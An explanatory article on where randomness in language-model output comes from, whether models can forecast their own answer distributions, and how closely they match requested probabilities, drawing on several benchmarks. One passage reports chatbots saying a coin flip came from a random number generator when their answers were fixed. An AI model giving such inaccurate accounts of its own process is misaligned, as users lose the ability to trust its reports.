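# Do language models know their outputs are random, and can they randomize on purpose?

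## Where does the randomness in a language model's answer come from?

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer a user's question by treating it as the beginning of a text and generating the continuation. Someone who asks the same question twice will often get two different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but someone who asks for a random number or a film recommendation can also get a different number or film.

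The randomness comes from the sampler, a program separate from the network. The network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the sampler uses a random number to pick one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains this division to copyright lawyers. Training produces a fixed set of weights, which determine a probability distribution over text, and only the selection from that distribution varies from run to run. After "Harry", a model may continue with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another, although the model has not changed.

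It is unclear how much a model can report about this arrangement. Explanations of sampling probably occur in the text that models learn from, so a model may well answer correctly that its replies vary, and still give a wrong figure for how often it would reply "heads" in a hundred runs. It is also unclear whether a model can use the randomness on purpose, for example by replying "heads" in half of all runs when a user asks for a fair coin flip. The network can only set the probabilities from which the sampler draws.

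### One step of generation

Models do not work on words directly. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

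pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a sampler setting. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unmodified next-token distribution.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service program whose next token is one of four actions. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax at temperature 1 turns these into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The sampler lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, a number from there up to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. If the number is 0.70, the program escalates the case, even though a lookup was three times as likely. The sampler then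 appends the selected token to the text, and the network computes new logits from the longer text for the next draw, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws.

The random number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm that gives the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) writes the sampler as a function that takes a distribution and a number between 0 and 1, and always returns the same token for the same two inputs. A standard network applies the same operations in the same order to the same text, and chance enters only when the sampler picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal warn against the common misreading that the network itself moves randomly between lines of thought.

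With only two options the arithmetic becomes very simple, because the ratio of their probabilities depends on nothing but the gap between their logits:

p(A) / p(B) = exp((z(A) − z(B)) / T)

An even split between two options requires a gap of 0 between their logits. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A fairly small error in the gap changes the split noticeably, since a gap of 1.5 already gives 82/18. At a gap of 14, the second option comes up about once in 1.2 million draws.

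Temperature changes the odds after the network has finished computing. The name comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes, and the setting typically applies only when the model is in use, not during training. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. In the customer-service example, the lookup's probability rises from 63.7% to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2. A temperature of 2 also turns a 70/30 split into roughly 60/40, whether or not the model arrived at 70/30 on purpose.

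Many samplers also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. This can remove an unlikely option entirely. With p set to 0.95, a 97/3 split becomes 100/0 because the first option reaches the threshold alone.

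At T = 0 the formula is undefined, so software that offers the setting usually skips the draw and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle the same prompt then always gets the same answer, but in practice it may not. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. Horace He of Thinking Machines, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), names varying server load as the main reason commercial models give unrepeatable output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small model. Running the same texts in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. If a model gave heads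 and tails equal probability, their logits would be tied, and rounding differences could decide between them. These differences can't replace a random draw, though, because nothing makes them favor each side half the time.

### What the network receives

At each step the network's input is the text so far, which consists of the provider's instructions, the user's prompt and the tokens already sampled for the current answer. It doesn't include the random number, or the temperature unless someone writes it into the prompt. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model has no direct access to the temperature, which is set in the request to run the model and differs from one conversation to the next. The text also doesn't record which tokens the sampler passed over or how probable the chosen one was. In the customer-service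 example, escalation had a probability of 20%, but it would appear the same way in the text if its probability had been 99%.

The network can still get some information about how its output is sampled. Text drawn at a high temperature tends to look odd, and Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model can infer its temperature from its own earlier output. The network also computes the token probabilities, and parts of that computation stay in memory for later steps, so a later step may well carry some trace of how likely an earlier token was. But nothing in the input reveals how a random draw will turn out, and the network receives the result only afterwards, as one more token of text.

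The sampler is a separate program, so a company can replace it without changing the network. Anthropic has done this to mark text as machine-written. According to its explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, the sampler picks the next word using a key and the few preceding words in place of an arbitrary random number generator. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a technical account of the method, this changes neither the network's computation nor the softmax.

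But outsiders cannot always control the sampler. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k. Anyone testing the randomness of such a model has to accept the provider's settings.

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the sampler draws that reasoning token by token as well. The randomness of the final answer can then come from much earlier in the text. If r stands for one possible stretch of reasoning, the chance of answer A over many runs is

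P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(A | r)

Suppose that a model's reasoning ends in a firm case for A in 70% of runs and a firm case for B in the other 30%. The final token is then nearly certain in every run, perhaps with a logit gap of 14, yet the answers still split 70/30 across runs. The final token's probabilities alone would not show this split.

### Ten calls or one series

A user who wants ten coin flips can send the prompt "Flip a coin" ten times in independent calls. Each call starts from the same text, without the answers from the other calls, so the network computes the same distribution each time (apart from the rounding differences above). If "heads" has a probability of 0.9, about nine of the ten answers will be heads, and later calls can't compensate by producing more tails.

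The user can also ask for all ten flips in one response. Each flip then becomes part of the text that the network receives before the next one, and the probability of the whole series is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x₁₀) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x₁₀ | x₁, …, x₉)

A model's success at writing a series of coin flips in one answer is weak evidence that it can randomize a single flip across independent calls, and vice versa. A model might open with heads 99% of the time and then correct any imbalance. Its ten-flip series would contain about five heads, but ten independent calls for one flip each would all return heads about 90% of the time. Another model might open with heads or tails equally often and then strictly alternate. It would produce the right frequencies in both tests, but each series would contain only one random choice, because the first flip determines the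 other nine.

### Measuring the distance from a target

To judge such results one needs a measure of how far a model's frequencies lie from the ones that the prompt asked for, the target distribution. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and over many calls the model returns A 90% of the time and B 10%. Both differences are 0.2, and the distance is half their sum, which is also 0.2. This means 20 of every 100 answers would have to switch from A to B to match the target. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means they don't overlap, as when the target is always A and the model always answers B.

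The cutoff between a good match and a bad one is a matter of choice. Simmons counts a language model as an approximate simulation of a coin if its frequencies are within some threshold distance of those an observer expects, but leaves both the threshold and the distance measure open. The number of calls also matters, since even a perfect sampler rarely scores exactly 0. A fair coin ends up 0.12 away from an even split on average after ten flips, and 0.04 away after a hundred. A study with few calls per prompt will therefore report some distance for any model. The measure also ignores order, so a strictly alternating series of heads and tails scores 0.

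### Knowing, stating and drawing

The probabilities that a network computes depend on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities after "The coin landed on" reflect how such sentences tend to continue in its training text. The familiar chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. This further training changes the weights and hence the logits, so a split that was even in the base model may become uneven, even if the tuned model has learned to write that a fair coin is equally likely to land on heads or tails.

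That last possibility is the reason to distinguish three abilities. A model knows that it is sampled if it can correctly answer questions about the process, such as whether the same prompt might get a different reply next time. It can state a distribution if it can write down the frequencies, either those a task calls for, such as one in six for each face of a die, or those its own answers would show if someone ran the prompt many times. It can draw from a distribution if its answers over many runs actually occur at those frequencies.

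A model can state a probability correctly without being able to sample from it. To state that a coin is fair, it has to put nearly all its probability on the tokens that spell out "50%", and the more probability they get, the more reliable the statement. To flip a fair coin with a one-word answer, it has to put equal probability on "heads" and "tails". The network's construction doesn't link these two distributions, so a model could write "50%" every time while its logits for heads and tails differ by 14. The two abilities are also separate in ordinary objects such as a die, which draws from an even distribution but states no odds.

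Drawing a random outcome also depends on the sampler, while correctly describing a coin need not. Simmons's example of a failure due to the sampling strategy is a model that assigns a probability of 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails", very close to what an observer expects of a fair coin. Under greedy decoding, this model would answer "Heads" on every run.

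## Do models know that asking again could give a different answer?

A chatbot can learn from text about other models that the same prompt may get a different reply next time. It would explain this the same way even if the operator had switched to greedy decoding and its replies had stopped varying.

How often a model gives a particular answer to a prompt depends on its weights. Two models could explain sampling in the same words, yet when asked to name a good film, one might name *Casablanca* in 95% of runs and the other in 20%. A model that states its own figure correctly has shown more than general knowledge of sampling, which doesn't include such figures. It may still have guessed well, since *Casablanca* is famous and anyone might expect a chatbot to name it often. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs forecasts of a model's answers to check against reruns, and preferably a second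 forecaster who knows about language models in general but not about this one.

Coin flips show how a correct general account can accompany a wrong forecast. In one user's informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT all answered heads when told to flip a coin, and tails when told to do it again. New chats and repeated attempts gave the same pattern. Yet many of them said that the result came from a random number generator or a simulated fair coin. A chatbot that can run code could call a real generator, but a flip written straight into the reply involves no such call. There is a grain of truth in the claim, because the sampler does use a pseudo-random number for every token. If "heads" has a probability of 0.999, however, that number almost never matters. The claim also amounts to a forecast that about half of all reruns would start with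 tails, and none of them did. (A model's claim to have secretly picked a number for a guessing game invites similar doubts.)

### Forecasting how often something will appear

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores such forecasts. The paper defines self-modeling as correctly answering questions about one's own behavior, by any method. The main benchmark has nine tasks, with prompts from four public test sets on math, coding, safety and social bias.

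The task closest to the question of reruns is FEATURE-RATE. The model receives a prompt and a feature that a program can check for, such as a length over 200 words or a loop in the code. It then states the probability that the feature would appear if it answered the prompt many times with resampling. In separate calls, the researchers run the prompt and count how often the feature appears. The score is 1 − (r − g)², where r is the forecast and g is the measured rate.

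In one example, the prompt asked for a Python function that finds how deeply the parentheses in a text are nested. Claude Opus 4.7 had to forecast how often its code would call any of a list of built-in functions, including max. It answered 0.92, reasoning that max was the usual choice for this problem and a manual comparison was rarer. Of five sampled answers, one called max and four used the manual comparison, so the measured rate was 0.20 and the score about 0.48. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 0.92, a count of one or zero would come up only about once in 5,200 tries. Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But the model's explanation suggests that it based its forecast on how people usually write this function, even though its own code usually used the manual comparison.

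A score of 0.48 is worse than it looks. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5 and so never scores below 0.75. And if a model almost never uses some feature, it can score close to 1 by always forecasting 0. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which gives the same answer every time. For rates, that answer is the model's true average over all the prompts. They call the difference skill, and for readable forecasts it comes to

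skill = Var(g) − mean of (r − g)²

Skill is positive only if the forecasts have a smaller mean squared error than the variance of the measured rates. The dummy predictor is fairly hard to beat because it uses the model's true average. Suppose the rates for two prompts are 0.2 and 0.4, and the model forecasts 0.6 and 0.8. It gets the difference between the prompts exactly right, but its squared error is 0.16 each time, compared with 0.01 for a constant forecast of 0.3, so its skill is −0.15. Forecasts with negative skill can therefore still contain information about the prompts, even though using them unadjusted is worse than using the average.

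In a second task, FLIP-RATE, the model forecasts how likely an edit to the prompt is to change the answer. The researchers pair answers to the original prompt with answers to the edited one and count the share of pairs that disagree. Some of that disagreement comes from ordinary variation between runs. If the answers split 70/30 both before and after the edit, 42% of the pairs will disagree even though the edit had no effect. A good forecast therefore requires some idea of how much the answers vary.

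Zeng and colleagues ran 18 models on the nine tasks. The highest average skill was +0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1, on a scale that ends at 1. This leaderboard is weak evidence about whether models know a rerun could differ, because it used a single answer per prompt and requested a temperature of 0. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models ran at temperature 1 because the providers enforce that setting. The rate measured from a single answer can only be 0 or 1, so the model is forecasting what it will do rather than how often it will do it. The average also includes two tasks on which the dummy predictor scores zero, so any partial success on them counts as skill.

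The raw scores on FEATURE-RATE are less impressive. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.767 on 100 questions each, barely more than the 0.75 guaranteed by always answering 0.5. To check whether the wording had lowered the scores, the researchers also asked how often the feature would be present if the model sampled an answer many times. The average rose only to 0.770.

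Yes-or-no questions can hide variation. In one such test, a word problem implied that a man weighs 498 pounds, and the edited version added a note that his recorded weight was 497. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would ignore the note and give the same total as before. The note changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini's in all ten. It changed Claude's in three of ten, but Claude's prediction counts as correct because most of its answers stayed the same. Models can also predict too much variation. On a multiple-choice question, Opus 4.7 gave itself a 0.6 probability of choosing option A, then chose B in all five samples.

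A tenth task is about the next-token distribution itself. Given a multiple-choice question, the model has to estimate the gap in probability between its two most likely answers, or name the second most likely. The researchers could check the answers of only the seven models whose token probabilities they could read. Adding the task lowered each model's average skill by 0.008 to 0.040. Because the average weights all tasks equally, drops this large imply that all seven did worse than the dummy predictor on the new task. One transcript suggests how this can happen. When asked for the gap, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, treated it in its written reasoning as a number it could choose, and tried 0.98, 0.85 and 0.6 before running out of tokens.

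### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained three small open models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The practice questions came from about 100 other datasets, and the answer key for each model came from its own behavior before training. This table gives skill on the two rate tasks before training and after training on questions of the same type:

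| Model | FEATURE-RATE before | FEATURE-RATE after | FLIP-RATE before | FLIP-RATE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.116 | −0.039 | −0.110 | −0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.050 | +0.076 | −0.069 | −0.025 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.103 | −0.037 | −0.048 | +0.006 |

All six figures improved, but four remain below zero. Training mostly brought the models up to about the level of a constant guess. A model could reach that level by making its forecasts less extreme, without learning anything about which prompts produce varied answers.

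Training on a mixture of all the tasks raised the nine-task average more clearly, from −0.007 to +0.092 for Llama, from +0.108 to +0.120 for Qwen and from +0.080 to +0.127 for GPT-OSS. Part of this gain came from better formatting, because the benchmark gives unreadable answers the worst possible score and some models often failed to produce an answer in the required format before training. The researchers estimate that better self-reports account for 88% of the improvement in raw scores for Qwen, 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS, and that readable formatting accounts for the rest.

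In an example transcript from the end of training, GPT-OSS-20B had to say how likely its answer was to include the letter label of a multiple-choice option. It reasoned that including the letter is common practice, so the probability should be fairly high, and answered 0.7. This earned a high reward, 1.41 out of 1.5, although nothing in the reasoning was specific to GPT-OSS.

### Describing the spread in words

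A forecast can be in words instead of numbers. A model unsure of France's main city could write that it is probably Paris but might be Toulouse or Marseille. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write such summaries of their own answer distributions.

Scoring a sentence against a distribution is difficult, so their measure, SelfReflect, uses a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model, and then 50 more in which they blank out one word at a time. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability of each possible word for the blank, once after reading the model's summary and once after reading the first 50 answers. If the summary carries the same information as the answers, the two estimates agree. If the summary mentions only Paris but the answers also include Toulouse, the judge will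 put nearly all the probability on Paris after reading the summary, but will give some to Toulouse after reading the answers. SelfReflect is the average distance between the two estimates, so lower is better.

The measure detects fairly small differences. In 94.2% of cases, it ranked a good summary above one that left out some of the possibilities and details. A language model that simply rated the summaries did so in 47.9% of cases, no better than chance.

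Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. Their baseline was each model's greedy answer, which normally contains one option and no alternatives. They then asked each model to summarize all the answers it might give, without showing it any samples. For 15 of the 20 models, this summary scored worse than the greedy answer, and no model improved by more than 1 point. A point is one thousandth, and most greedy answers scored between 90 and 110 points. The researchers also asked 16 of the models to reason step by step first, which raised scores by at most 2 points and lowered Gemma 3 27B's by 20. The other four models, which had been trained specifically for reasoning, all scored worse than their own greedy answers.

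The greedy answer is hard to beat as a summary because the model often has only one answer to a question. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half of the questions, and for those, that answer is already a perfect summary. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoning summary offered several possibilities although its sampled answers all agreed. It seems to have listed answers that someone might give rather than the answers it would give itself. The greedy answer had the opposite problem on 46% of questions, where it named one option but the samples contained several.

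Summaries improved when the model saw its own samples. The researchers drew 20 answers in independent calls, put them into the prompt and asked the same model to summarize them. These summaries scored better than the greedy answer for 19 of the 20 models, by 4 to 14 points. The exception was the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. On one subset of questions, the model's summaries scored 88 and summaries that people wrote from the same kind of samples scored 90, which is slightly worse because lower scores are better.

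So the models could describe a distribution, including which answers were more likely, but they lacked information about their own. Sampling supplies that information by turning the probabilities into text, which any competent model could read and summarize, even if another model produced it. Drawing 20 answers and summarizing them took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the greedy answer alone.

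The information is hard to get otherwise, plausibly because of how models compute probabilities. A model computes its probability of answering "heads" in one word in a single step, but the probability that a page of code will contain a call to max is a sum over all the ways the code could begin and continue, and no single step computes that sum. Even in the one-word case, the network computes the probability when it processes the original prompt. A question about that prompt is a different text with a different next-token distribution, so to answer it well the network would have to reproduce the original computation while processing the question.

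### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A model that forecasts its own rates well might only have learned how chatbots usually behave, and be a typical chatbot itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this explanation in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models (some of them the same model with and without reasoning) behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each school subject. The models then forecast these rates, and the researchers computed the correlation between forecast and behavior. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a model isn't penalized for being uniformly too optimistic.

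When the models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts had almost no correlation with their own behavior (+0.04). The correlation rose to +0.24 when they could read the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model to forecast what capable AI agents in general would do, and these forecasts correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.28. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves correlated with it at +0.35, perhaps partly because averaging cancels some noise. In a one-to-one comparison, a model's forecasts correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior.

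This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model could then describe itself correctly by describing models in general. Models do behave nearly alike on some of the evaluations. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in which exam subjects a model does poorly on is specific to that model. That share reached 97% on evaluations of whether an AI agent follows its rules, and the models' forecasts missed most of this model-specific variation. Frontier models did not forecast detectably better than small ones.

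Asking about "you" did change the level of the answer. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, models forecast rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a small correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behavior. That correlation could come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions well. The rates also pool different questions within a subject or scenario, so they capture variation between prompts as well as between reruns of one prompt.

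Trained models sometimes predict their own behavior better than another model does, but not always. After training on flip-rate questions, Qwen3-8B reached a skill of 0.129 in predicting its own behavior, while GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.067 in predicting Qwen's. GPT-OSS also predicted its own behavior better than Qwen did, with a skill of 0.125 against Qwen's 0.085. But Qwen predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behavior.

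The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from Introspect-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) to test whether models have privileged access to their own behavior. One of its tasks uses 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The model reasons through each dilemma ten times, each time writing down its probabilities of taking action A and action B. In separate runs, the model must predict, without reasoning, the probabilities it would write down after reasoning, and its prediction is compared with the average from the ten runs. As a control, the model also answers the dilemma itself without reasoning.

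The prediction from OpenAI's GPT 5.2 came much closer to the target than the control did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It would have come no closer than the control if it had merely repeated the model's first reaction. Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Across the benchmark's tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which the researchers interpret as evidence of privileged access.

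The choice of dilemmas may favor this result. The researchers kept only dilemmas on which three language models disagreed, so a forecaster that assumes everyone shares its view will do badly on other models and well on itself, even without any self-knowledge. The control guards against this for GPT 5.2, but the comparison between models has no such control.

Another, more modest explanation for the gap between prediction and control is that the prediction prompt mentions detailed step-by-step thinking, which may be enough to produce a more considered answer. What the researchers found inside another model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this. With the prediction prompt, one late layer spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of it.

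The target is the probabilities that the model wrote down. Nobody counted how often it chose A or B, so a model that always writes "70%" and then always picks A would pass. The task shows that some models can predict their own later statements, which is a weaker ability than predicting how their choices would vary across reruns.

### The missing direct test

Some experiments avoid self-reports. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests whether models can act on knowledge of their internal states, and finds increasingly strong evidence of some such abilities in frontier models released since early 2024. In one game, the model learns that its previous answer to a question was wrong but can't see that answer, and must choose a different one. A model that knows what it would have said can avoid saying it again. In a control version, the model learns only that its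 response was lost. The game rewards a model for knowing its favorite answer, not for knowing how much its answers vary. A model that picks A in 60% of runs and B in 40% could know these figures exactly and still not know which one it picked last time.

A direct test would ask a model how likely two independent calls with the same prompt are to give different answers. If pᵢ is the share of runs that end in answer i, the correct reply is

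D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Researchers could estimate D from a hundred reruns per prompt and score the forecasts as Zeng and colleagues do. No published study appears to have done this across a range of prompts, though FEATURE-RATE with several samples per prompt comes closest. The most useful prompts would be those where a forecast based on general knowledge is wrong. For example, a model using general knowledge about coin flips would forecast a D of 0.5, but if it says heads every time, its actual D is 0.

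## How close do models come when asked for one random choice?

How often a model gives each answer is easier to measure than its self-knowledge. Since at least 2023, researchers have sent models the same request for one random choice in independent calls and counted the answers. The results depend a good deal on the model, the wording and the number of options, but no model has yet matched a real random number generator across a range of requests.

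### Early measurements

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They collected 510 answers from ChatGPT-4 and 200 from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and both sets were far from even. For Meta's open LLaMa models, they computed the chance of each number directly from the network's probabilities. Their prompts included up to ten example numbers from a real random number generator. With many examples, the largest LLaMa models came fairly close to an even spread, although the result varied with the choice of examples. All the models struggled with a harder task, writing short sentences from a toy grammar with a set probability for each rule. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest LLaMa, had larger errors than its base model.

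In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, without giving examples. He used seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination and 75,600 in total. When the range was 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 about 80% of the time. Even at temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all 100 English calls, but in only 34 of the 100 Japanese calls.

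As a check, he ran Python's random integer function through the same statistical test. Its results looked random, with an average p-value of 0.47. In the range from 1 to 5, the highest p-value of any model was about 2 in 10¹⁵, from Llama 3.1-8B. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before answering, sometimes for minutes, and proposed coin flips, dice or a Python function that it could not run. Its answers had similar biases to the other models'.

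### Asking for a stated percentage

A request for "a random number" doesn't specify that every number should be equally likely. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) stated the probability in the prompt. They described a biased coin and asked for a single digit, "1" with probability p or "0" with probability 1 − p. They made 100 independent calls for each value of p and counted the ones.

If a model followed the instruction, the share of ones would rise in a straight line with p. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share stayed near 0% until p reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%. When the prompt asked for a 45% chance of "1", the model answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls, and when the prompt asked for 49%, it almost always answered "0". Seven other models showed the same jump. Yang and Zhang used five models for most of their later experiments: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen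 3.

If a model always gives the likelier of two options, its total variation distance from the target distribution equals the probability of the other option. The distance is 0.49 for a 49/51 target and 0.05 for a 5/95 target, and it averages 0.25 over all possible targets. A test that uses mostly lopsided targets will therefore make such a model look fairly accurate.

Some small models don't even favor the likelier outcome. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and the model put a probability of 67.8% on heads. The distance between the two probabilities is 0.673, whereas always answering tails would have given a distance of 0.005.

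Yang and Zhang at first suspected the temperature was too low, so they raised it from 1 to 2, the highest setting Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. The curve was still a step. Temperature 2 halves every logit gap, so if the 2% figure had come from the final token's logits alone, it should have risen to about 12.5%. The gap may have been much wider than the 2% figure suggests, or the model may have settled on "0" in its reasoning, which would have made the final token nearly certain at any temperature.

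With three options, the models' behavior was harder to predict. The prompt set the probability of "1" at 40% and varied that of "2" from 0% to 60%, with the remainder going to "0". When "1" was clearly the most likely option, all five models gave it nearly every time. They also nearly always gave "0" when its target was 60% and the target for "2" was 0%. But when the targets were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the share of zeros ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Yang and Zhang suspected a bias against the token "0", or against whichever option the prompt listed last.

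To look for such biases, they asked the models to choose between two words with a 50% probability each, using 11 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon". Qwen 3 mostly chose the word that came first. Order had a milder effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tracked one word from each pair, and the model chose it in 75.5% of calls when it came first and in 62.6% when it came second.

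Changing the target probability by one percentage point overrode all of these preferences. When the tracked word came first but had a probability of 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose it in any of the 11 pairs, not even "sun". The model seems to pick the word with the larger percentage and to use its preference for a word or position only to break ties.

The step also appeared when the models had to work out the percentage themselves. In one task, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well, while 1,000 earlier fragments had matched only gene A and 1,500 had matched only gene B. The prompt asked for a choice that would keep the final counts as close as possible to the genes' real activity, which means choosing A 40% of the time. All five models reached this figure in their reasoning but chose A in almost none of the calls. A laboratory that relied on them would assign nearly every ambiguous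 fragment to gene B.

### Telling an error from noise

In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so about 95% of the time there will be between 40 and 60 heads. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a one only twice when the target was 45 times, which is more than eight standard deviations too few.

Noise also shrinks as the number of calls grows, but bias does not. With 10,000 calls the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point, but a model that gives "1" 2% of the time would still be 43 points below the target. Someone simulating a survey with such a model would get the same wrong split from 10,000 calls as from 100, only measured more precisely.

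Noise is a bigger problem when there are many options. If a perfect generator draws 100 numbers from 1 to 100, about 37 never come up, so the total variation distance from an even spread is about 0.37. Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average distance a perfect generator would show with the same number of draws. They call the remainder excess distance.

With open models, researchers can avoid sampling noise by computing the probability of every answer directly. Ansari (2026) did this for 18 lines of open models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, much as Renda and colleagues had done for LLaMa. When the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B had to pick a random integer from 1 to 30, with its reply starting with "Answer:", it gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. Its distance from an even spread was 0.966, where the maximum is 0.967. Across models, cutting off unlikely tokens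 with a top-p of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance, so most of the error came from the networks' own probabilities rather than the sampler.

The biases are consistent enough to identify a model, which would not be possible if they were just noise. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes IRIS, a tool that sends short requests for random output, such as a coin flip, a digit or a string of bits. With 16 requests, it told 45 models apart with 90% accuracy.

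### A benchmark of 448 tasks

People might ask a model to simulate much more than coin flips and lists of integers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models on 15 distributions. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues ran 20 models on their larger benchmark from June 2026, *UNPREDICTABENCH*, which has 448 tasks based on 40 distributions.

Some tasks name the distribution and its parameters, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. Others describe a situation, such as an inspection of six machine parts, each with its own chance of failure, and the model has to answer how many might fail. The model also has to produce the random output of short Python programs, shuffle lists, and respond to scenarios such as two data packets racing through a network. The researchers sent each task in 100 independent calls at temperature 1, with reasoning turned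 off.

They scored the answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, the test compares the share of the model's answers at or below x with the same share among 10,000 draws from the true distribution. It then takes the largest difference across all values of x. The model fails the task if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

This is a lenient standard. With 100 answers, the cutoff is a difference of about 0.22, so a model that should flip a fair coin could answer heads in 70 of 100 calls and still pass. An ordinary random number generator passes every task. This table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models passed when the test used their first 2, 20 or 100 answers:

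| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8 | 68.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.0 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93.5 | 35.1 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.9 | 16.8 | 3.4 |

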